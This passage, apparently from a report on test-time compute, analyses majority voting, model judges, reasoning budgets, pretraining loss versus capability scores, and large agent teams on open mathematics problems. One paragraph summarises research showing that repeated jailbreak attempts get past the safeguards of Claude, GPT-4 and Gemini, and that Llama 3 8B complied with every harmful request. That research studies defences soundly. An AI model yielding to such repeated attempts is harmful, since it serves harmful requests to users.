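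Now suppose that the right answer still comes up 30% of the time, but one particular wrong answer comes up 40% of the time because the problem contains a trap. The remaining 30% of samples are spread among other wrong answers. A vote among 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is right less than once in ten thousand, so spending more makes the result worse. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that as the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability in a single sample, so the most likely answer wins whether or not it is right.

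Voting can therefore solve only the problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this limit using 256 samples from the very small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on each of 500 MATH problems. At least one sample was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems like the 30% example, where the wrong answers were scattered.

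The title *When More Sampling Hurts* is true of individual problems but too strong for benchmarks as a whole, where the paper's own data show voting accuracy reaching a plateau and staying there. *Best-of-∞* (2025) likewise found that voting accuracy rises as more answers are sampled, with a few exceptions, and plotted the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B approaching its limit on four datasets.

Coverage can also mislead on multiple-choice tests. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) found that on MMLU, a general knowledge test, a vote among 32 samples trailed coverage by 22.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 10.8 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. MMLU questions have four options, so 32 random guesses would include the right one 99.99% of the time. Some of the gap therefore comes from lucky guesses that no selector could turn into a higher score.

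### Models as judges

The best recent results without an exact verifier come from asking models to compare candidates. *GenSelect* (2025) has a reasoning model read all the candidates together and choose one, with knockout rounds when there are more than about 16. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) uses RL to train small models to do the same.

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's small, cheap model, eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Model-based critics discarded weak fixes, and then a model compared the remaining fixes in pairs to choose one. The selector had no access to the benchmark's grading tests. The system solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 79.0% for a perfect selector, so it achieved 78% of the possible gain.

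The table compares this with older experiments that used weaker selectors. The two rows for Llama-3-8B-Instruct use the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues released.

| Task | Model | Samples | One sample right | Any sample right | Submitted answer right | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 27% | 98% | 41% | vote or reward model |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 77% | 100% | 87% | vote |
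| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 27% | 88% | 45% | vote |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% | models as judges |

For the first row, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the submitted score only from 40.5% to 41.4%. GPT-5.4 nano also had little to gain from more attempts. With 16 attempts instead of eight, even a perfect selector would have scored only 79.2%. Of the tasks that the eight-attempt system still failed, 89% had no correct fix among the eight.

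Sunkaraneni and colleagues argue that a selector need only be slightly better than chance. If a judge prefers the right answer 60% of the time, a majority of r independent judgements will pick the wrong answer from a pair with probability at most e^(−0.02r), or about 0.25% at 300 judgements. The argument depends on the judgements being independent. Iyengar, using the recorded verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, found that a third of the answers fooled at least six of the judges. Judging nine times instead of once changed the submitted score on those problems by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change added up to 4.8 points, so whether repeated judging helps has to be measured task by task.

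Newer models often give less varied answers, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) drew five answers to each question in the hardest part of GPQA from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B. All five were the same for 87.5% of the questions. A perfect selector would have added about 3 points, and the model-based selectors it tested did more harm than good. The model was right less than half the time, so it was often giving the same wrong answer five times, which sampling can't fix.

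### Which records a buyer can repeat

Best-of-n suits tasks that a model sometimes solves and whose answers are easy to check strictly. Formal proofs are the clearest case, followed by programs with thorough tests. ARC-AGI puzzles partly qualify, since a solver can try a proposed rule on the example grids, although a rule may fit all of them and still be wrong. The method helps little with open-ended writing, where only a vote or a reward model can choose, or with problems where the model makes the same mistake every time.

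On a suitable task, a customer with a selector and enough money can set a record this way. Sunkaraneni and colleagues, who work at universities and did not train GPT-5.4 nano, bought its output and scored 9 points higher than a single attempt does. A cut-down version of their selection process scored 76.2% for $1.10 per task. They compare this with an outside result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model per token, which scored 76.4% for $1.05. They say the comparison is loose, but it suggests that at about a dollar per task, sampling only matched a model already on sale.

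When a model is on sale, a best-of-n record mostly shows what any buyer with enough money could already do, so the date that matters is when the model went on sale. A buyer may be unable to repeat the result if the developer keeps the selector private or, as with the o3 preview, never sells the model.

An evaluator could also estimate how well such a buyer would do without paying for all the samples. Schaeffer and colleagues fit the spread of p across tasks from a modest number of attempts, then calculate coverage at large n. In tests on synthetic data, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less inference than fitting the curve directly. Iyengar's method also allows for the verifier's mistakes. In a test with real model answers and a simulated verifier, it used 32 samples per problem to predict the submitted score at up to 8,192 samples. Its average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a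 simple power law.

The same arithmetic applies to people trying to get round a model's safeguards, who need only one success and can usually recognise it. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues found the same power law in repeated attempts to make Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models comply with harmful requests. Schaeffer and colleagues later traced it to the same cause, a small share of requests with a very low p. Llama 3 8B's safeguards failed faster, and it complied with every request in the test within the allowed attempts.

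## Longer reasoning and the training it depends on

Besides drawing more samples, a developer can use more inference compute by letting a model write more in each sample. The o3 preview did both on the ARC-AGI puzzles, with each sample running to about 56,000 tokens. A model's reasoning budget is the number of tokens it may use for thinking before it answers. Raising the budget can raise the score without changing the weights, but mostly in models that have learned in training to use the extra tokens. That complicates the claim that a record came without a larger training run.

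### Spending more within one attempt

A language model does the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes. If a question takes more steps than the model can carry out for one token, it has to spread the work over several. To multiply 47 by 86, it can write 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two to get 4,042. The model reads each intermediate result when it picks later tokens, so these results work like scratch paper.

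With tokens to spare, the model can also check the answer another way, such as 50 × 86 minus 3 × 86. If the two results disagree, it can backtrack. It cannot erase anything, so it has to write that a step was wrong and start again from before it. The abandoned work stays in the text, and its tokens cost as much as any others.

A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking and then gives its answer. Companies let customers influence how soon that happens. OpenAI's o-series models had low, medium and high settings, while Anthropic's 2025 Claude models accepted a maximum number of tokens. Neither method fixes the length exactly. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the number of tokens the models wrote. Readers can therefore infer little about the compute behind a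 score "at high effort" unless the developer also publishes a token count.

Long reasoning has two limits that best-of-n avoids. The model must write its tokens in order, so twice as much reasoning takes about twice as long, however many chips the developer owns. The reasoning must also fit in the context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle at once.

### The o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 announcement of o1, was the first public statement from a leading lab that more compute in training and more compute at inference both improved the same model. Two of its charts show o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, with one attempt per problem. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute the model used for thinking. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but the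 compute axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along them multiply compute by the same factor, and each further point of accuracy took more compute than the one before.

OpenAI did not publish the amounts of compute, so outsiders could not work out how much RL would give the same improvement as a given amount of thinking. The charts also vary one thing at a time, so they don't show whether more thinking would have helped a version of o1 that had received little RL. Without knowing that, one can't credit the gain to inference alone.

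The announcement offers some indirect evidence on this. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in one attempt and 13.4% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 samples. o1 solved 74.4% in one attempt and 83.3% with the same vote. Using 64 times as much inference thus raised GPT-4o's score by 4 percentage points, while replacing it with o1 raised the single-attempt score by 65. However, voting is a poor way to use extra inference on a weak model, and OpenAI did not report what GPT-4o scored when made to reason at length.

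OpenAI credits RL with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. o1's gain over GPT-4o varied by subject. On GPQA's science questions, o1 scored 92.8% in physics against 59.5% for GPT-4o, but 69.2% against 61.6% in biology. On the general knowledge test MMLU, it gained less than 3 points.

o1's gains on ARC-AGI-1 shrank faster than a steady rise on a logarithmic axis would suggest. The first near-doubling of tokens per puzzle added 10.5 points, and a further 70% added 4.

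### Changing only the budget

The most informative public experiments hold a model's weights fixed and change only how long it reasons. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, so the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there, but after "Wait" it went through the word again and found three.

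They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model not built for long reasoning, and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning written by a Google model. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems solved.

| | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 420 | 97 |
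| After fine-tuning | 15 | 463 | 112 |
| After fine-tuning, with budget forcing | 17 | 465 | 118 |

The often-quoted rise from 50% to 57% on AIME is two problems out of 30, which could easily be luck. Over all three tests, fine-tuning added 65 correct answers and budget forcing another 10. Fine-tuning also made the model reason at greater length by default, so the 65 came from both new weights and more inference, as did o3's gain over GPT-4o. Spending more inference on voting would not have produced them without fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 64 samples per problem from the original Qwen model, and its score never reached the fine-tuned model's.

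The gains from "Wait" flattened out by the sixth use, when the model tended to fall into repetitive loops. Asking for more reasoning in the prompt worked less well. The model couldn't reliably count its tokens when given a token limit, and it wrote fewer but longer steps when given a step limit. When the prompt allowed up to 512 steps, its reasoning overran the context window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems and accuracy fell sharply.

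Other small models gained even less from a bare "Wait". *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports tests on a version of Qwen 7B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Forcing one continuation with "Wait" moved its AIME 2024 score from 44.9% to 45.6%, which is within the margin of error. The researchers then replaced the word with a new token and used RL to train only that token's numerical representation. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, "Wait" had raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.7%, and the trained token raised it to 94.6%. Training this one token made the gain from forced continuation several times larger on these easier problems, though it barely helped on AIME.

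### When more reasoning lowers the score

Longer reasoning can make a model less accurate beyond some point. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, applied the "Wait" method to three small models that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's output. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on three sets of mathematics problems.

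Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion. They found that a model's answers become more varied as its reasoning lengthens, and they argue that a little more variety sometimes produces the right answer by chance, while a lot scatters the answers too widely. But "illusion" goes too far, because the model solves more problems at 1,100 tokens than at 385. A safer reading is that forcing a small model to continue past the point where it would stop is a crude way to spend tokens.

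Ghosal and colleagues recommend splitting the same budget across several shorter attempts and taking a vote, which scored up to 22% higher than one long attempt at a budget of 16,000 tokens. They used the same trained model for both methods. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that one long attempt beats voting, but they compared long reasoning by a fine-tuned model with votes from the model before fine-tuning, so the winner had also had more training. They also found that combining several samples from their fine-tuned model raised its score further than lengthening a single one. Both sets of results fit a rule of training first, then lengthening the reasoning until it stops helping, then using any remaining budget for more samples.

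Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which larger models also fail this way. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant probability statements, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer, because it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. When the distraction was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3's rose with a larger reasoning budget.

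In Gema and colleagues' most dramatic result, DeepSeek's R1 dropped from 70% to 30% when there were five distractors, but this happened only when they set no reasoning budget. In that setup, they drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length and found that the longer ones were more often wrong. A model may write more because it is confused, in which case cutting the length would not help. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own model and suspected that the short attempts were the ones that had been on the right track from the start.

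These tasks were built to expose failures, and on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks accuracy held up with longer reasoning. More often, longer reasoning simply fails to improve accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 models on questions that depend on factual knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained 3–5% on one of the benchmarks between low and medium effort and nothing more at high, although its reasoning more than doubled in length. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did improve by over 6% on short factual questions when their budget rose from 256 tokens to 1,024, mainly because the smaller budget had cut them off in the middle of their reasoning. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and GPT-5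 mini made up more false answers the longer it reasoned.

The point where longer reasoning stops helping depends on the model as well as the task. Ghosal and colleagues' small model peaked at 1,100 tokens, and the s1 model reached its best AIME score at about 7,300. The o3 preview wrote nearly eight times as many tokens per sample as s1, though on different problems, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether shorter reasoning would have done as well. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their plateaus don't show how far a current model can usefully reason. The reasoning budget still seems to matter a great deal, since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software rose by more than 27 points between no reasoning and the maximum.

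### Equal pretraining loss, unequal scores

These experiments used small models or narrow tests. For the models that set records, the best evidence on what training contributed comes from Kaplan's December 2026 comparison of OpenAI's models. It uses the pretraining losses that OpenAI had published two weeks earlier. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

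Kaplan set these losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one number by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The figures below appear in both *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

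| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points on the index. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss improved by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, so the gap between those two models amounts to about a month of progress. GPT-4.5 was more than a year ahead of o3 by the same measure, yet it scored 12 points lower. A limit based only on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

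Twenty-two points looks like well over a year of progress, since the best public models have gained about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's own index. That conversion is rough. According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The comparison holds pretraining constant as far as loss can measure it. Two models with the same loss may still come from different pretraining runs, and a test on OpenAI's code could miss a difference in, say, chemistry. But only a large hidden difference could account for 22 points, so most of the gain must have come after pretraining.

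Comparing GPT-4o with o1 and o3 doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of inference, because OpenAI changed both together. GPT-4o answers more or less directly, whereas o1 and o3 had a great deal of RL and also write long reasoning before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from RL. That is probably right in the sense that o3 could not reason so well without it, but it doesn't show that RL would have produced the same score on a GPT-4o-sized token budget. As with the ARC-AGI scores, the comparison doesn't include a run of either model at the other's budget, so the 22 points cannot be divided between RL and inference.

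The 22 points also don't include the kind of spending behind the ARC-AGI record. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations, so o3's 149 reflects an inference budget available to customers. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations, which is a good reason not to compare the two companies' scores.

Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o reasoned at length before answering, so the 10-point gap between them is a rough estimate of the gain from better pretraining alone. The table doesn't include a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's later training, which might have beaten all four. Low pretraining loss and heavy RL can be combined, and the table gives no reason to think that pretraining had stopped helping.

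Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The larger jump came with Claude 3.7, the first of the three to offer long reasoning. The earlier gain of 2.9 points shows that later training can help a little without long reasoning. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. One unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4), a small version of the reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3.

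Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from GPT-4.5, then, nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would affect the three-year comparison more than the one between GPT-4o and o3.

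Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a separate estimate based on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov measured the pretraining loss of 19 such reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a straight-line relationship between loss, release date and Epoch AI's public index. At a fixed loss, the index rose 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall. The results were similar whether he measured loss on code or on web text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorts its figures.

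Every model in Ivanov's sample already used long reasoning, so the 6.9 points exclude the initial gain from moving beyond direct answers. They measure the combined effect of later improvements in training and reasoning. The figure doesn't separate the two, because newer models may differ both in how long they reason and in how well they were trained to do it. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

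### How large the extra training has to be

Judging by pretraining loss, "without a larger training run" is a fair description of o3's pretraining. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it holds for training as a whole, because OpenAI has not published how much compute o3's RL used. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. If so, some of the compute used to train o3 went to inference. The phrase is strictly true only of gains made with the weights held fixed, such as the 11.8 points o3 gained on ARC-AGI-1 when the number of samples rose from 6 to 1,024.

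The amount of training that makes long reasoning worthwhile varies enormously. Ord estimates that the later training of xAI's Grok 4 used about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold for the EU's extra duties, and thinks it improved the model little. The s1 fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At roughly 10^15 operations per second per chip, that is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, around four million times less than Grok 4's later training.

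Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that so little training was enough because the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and the 1,000 examples only activated it. But the choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a random thousand from the same filtered collection gave 36.7% on AIME instead of 50%. The worked reasoning in the examples came from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a model whose training Google had already paid for.

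Whichever explanation is right, the training run that let an ordinary model gain from a bigger budget was about 400,000 times too small to reach the EU's threshold by itself. A regulator who looked only for large runs would have missed it, even though it nearly doubled the model's AIME score, and would have noticed Grok 4's, which may have achieved very little.

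## Large teams of agents on open problems

The o3 preview set its record on puzzles whose answers ARC Prize already had. In 2026 AI companies began to spend heavily on problems that nobody had solved, and the largest efforts ran thousands of agents at once. An agent is a model that uses software tools in a loop: it writes a command, such as a short program, reads the result and chooses its next step. In September 2026 a team of about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The agents wrote about 2,300 times as many tokens as the o3 preview had used for 1,024 samples on one ARC-AGI puzzle.

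### How a team divides the work

*More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes serial spending on one long attempt from parallel spending on several shorter ones. Serial spending is slow, while parallel attempts can't use each other's ideas. Agents in a team also work at the same time, but they message each other, so one agent can build on a result another has just found.

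Suppose a proof has ten steps and an agent gets any given step right one time in ten. An agent that attempts the whole proof alone succeeds about once in ten billion tries. If a team of agents can check each step as it arrives and keep the correct ones, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 100 in total. When each step depends on the one before, the team still has to go through ten rounds. But if 100 agents attempt the same step at once, the chance that they all fail is only 0.003%, so each round takes about as long as one attempt. Using more than 100 agents hardly saves any time.

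This arithmetic assumes that the team already knows which ten steps lead to the answer. On an open problem, finding them is usually the hard part, and agents can waste days on a plan that cannot work. A large team can reduce this risk by pursuing several plans at once.

Smaller teams often give agents different jobs. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system in which one agent manages a store of knowledge, another writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and a third writes them in Lean. The agents work in a closed loop with Lean's checker. The system solved ten open problems over two months and could take feedback from mathematicians along the way. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with a prover, a proof-checker and a "checker of the checker".

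### What a proof checker adds

Agents can review each other's work without Lean, but small error rates add up in a long argument. If 5% of the steps that reviewers approve are wrong, a ten-step proof is sound 60% of the time and a hundred-step proof only 0.6% of the time. Lean's checker rejects invalid steps, so a team can safely build on thousands of accepted ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question, but that takes far less reading than checking the whole proof.

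Until recently this kind of checking was too slow for most research. According to *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026), writing a proof in Lean used to take years of expert work and now "costs mostly compute". The paper's main example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of the theorem, which its agents had produced in eleven days of largely autonomous work.

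Lean also affects how models are trained. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that developers now use checkable results as rewards in reinforcement learning, and calls the Lean compiler the "supreme verifier" for mathematics. Training has therefore improved models most in the subjects where heavy inference is easiest to use, which makes it harder to tell how much of a record result is due to training and how much to inference.

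### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

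According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), on 1 September researchers started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that an Euler flow can break down even with no outside force.

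After that success, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and added these to new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. OpenAI does not mention agents using Lean during the search.

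Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. That direction was substantial, since people decided which problem should get more agents and when to share ideas between groups.

OpenAI says the Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Across 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens per agent and one message from each every 20 minutes. Generating 130 billion tokens with the hypothetical trillion-weight model used earlier would take about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the EU's training threshold. The real figure may be several times higher, because this estimate excludes the computation for processing the agents' input, and OpenAI's model may be larger.

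OpenAI's written account doesn't give a cost, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives told journalists it was in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, or $50 per million tokens. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, several times the value of the prize. Like the o3 estimate, this one applies one model's price to another that was not on sale, and leaves out input tokens.

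Reading can make up most of an agent's tokens. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 coding agents on an open-source project for 30 days. The agents used 603 billion tokens, twice the output of OpenAI's whole mathematics effort, at only about $2 per million. Most of those tokens were presumably text the agents read, which costs much less than text they write, so token totals are comparable only if they count the same things. Steinberger's project also shows that very large agent budgets are no longer confined to record attempts.

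### The spending or the new model?

The Navier–Stokes agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI had been training it only since 28 August, four days before the effort began. That is short for a pretraining run, so this was probably a later stage of training on an existing model, though OpenAI doesn't say. Training continued during the search, and the researchers switched the agents to a further trained version when it became available.

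The model weights and the spending both changed within the same 88 hours. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to run GPT-6 Astra with the same 10,000 agents, or the new model with a much smaller team. It has published neither test. The public record indicates that OpenAI used both a better model and enormous spending, but it doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

The Euler result suggests that the model mattered a great deal. One hundred agents worked for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. At the same average writing speed, the Euler proof took somewhat under a billion tokens, or roughly $40,000 at Astra's price. A university department could afford that if the model were on sale. But Euler was expected to be easier, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger team was unnecessary for Navier–Stokes.

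Credit is also disputed. OpenAI started after hearing rumours about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. It denies seeing that work but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 took far less inference. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps, and computer scientists had assumed that even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

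An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. That is about what the average agent wrote in the Navier–Stokes run, and a quarter of what the o3 preview used on one coloured-grid puzzle at its expensive setting. At GPT-6 Astra's price, those tokens would cost $700. The internal model's price is unknown, but even at ten times that rate the run would have cost only $7,000.

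Heavy spending on the successful attempt therefore cannot explain the 3-SAT record, and the new model is the likely cause. Anthropic's statement doesn't give the size of that model's training run, so outsiders can't tell whether the advance came from a larger run or a better method. They also don't know whether a released model could have found the algorithm with a larger budget. An internal OpenAI model independently proved a similar result at about the same time, which fits the idea that a new generation of models had become able to solve the problem.

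*Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* describes a case between these extremes, in which a team of agents at Anthropic found an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme, a candidate for a standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. The human operator had no particular expertise in the area and only managed the project. The key idea came from a pair of agents working together, which is some evidence that communication helped, beyond the benefit of more attempts.

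| Result | Scale of the run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT algorithm (Anthropic) | 14 million output tokens | $700 at GPT-6 Astra's price |
| Euler breakdown (OpenAI) | nearly 100 agents, 50 hours | $40,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price |
| Attack on a signature scheme (Anthropic) | team of agents, 60 hours | $100,000 at customer prices |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown (OpenAI) | 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens | $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's price |

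These figures cover only successes, so they understate the inference spending behind a discovery. OpenAI spent 170 billion of its 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and its announcement reports only the Euler solution from that part. Anthropic's statement doesn't count failed runs or other problems the model may have tried. Failures are common in this kind of work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* credits two systems, from Harmonic and DeepMind, with resolving 13 of some 700 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

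### Scores that depend on the budget

Nobody has published a controlled comparison for the mathematical discoveries, but AISI has made something close to one on cybersecurity tasks. AISI measures a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with up to 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with up to 50 million. For the best models, the same increase raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

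Using twenty times as many tokens therefore multiplied the time horizon by six or seven, and moving to the best models multiplied it by about three at either budget, so the two gains compound. The o3 and Navier–Stokes results lack this comparison of weaker and stronger models at both low and high spending. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a small fixed budget increasingly understates what the best models can do. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

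AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound. Models solved around 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. In one simulated attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can in code and mathematics.

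Long tasks also need more tokens. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which means the tokens an agent needs rise nearly in proportion to the time the task takes a human. Its rounded examples, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, rise much faster, so they are a poor basis for predicting how many tokens a long project will need.

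Evaluators cap budgets partly because testing is expensive. In earlier cybersecurity work, AISI reported that most attempts cost from under $1 to about $20 on average, and some of the hardest cost close to $100. Evaluators also need repeated attempts at many tasks. An evaluator with a capped budget cannot check what 10,000 agents could do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, updated its time-horizon measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models, so its results don't directly measure the unreleased models behind the Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse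 on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A larger team of agents would produce more designs, but without an automatic checker like Lean, people would have to read them all.

METR has also compared the cost of agents with the cost of people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up a program that people had already heavily optimised. METR allowed each model up to $10,000 per run and estimated that human experts cost about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. It then estimated each model's expenditure horizon, which is roughly how much the model can spend before people become the cheaper way to make progress. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, but by its estimates even the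 best model stopped being cheaper than people on this task well before it reached the spending limit.

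## How much training compute inference can replace

Rules for training runs are based on FLOP, so a natural way to judge an expensive demonstration is to estimate how large a training run would have given the same score without the extra inference. The demonstration itself usually takes few FLOP, but that training run may be enormous, and its size is much harder to estimate.

### The FLOP in a demonstration

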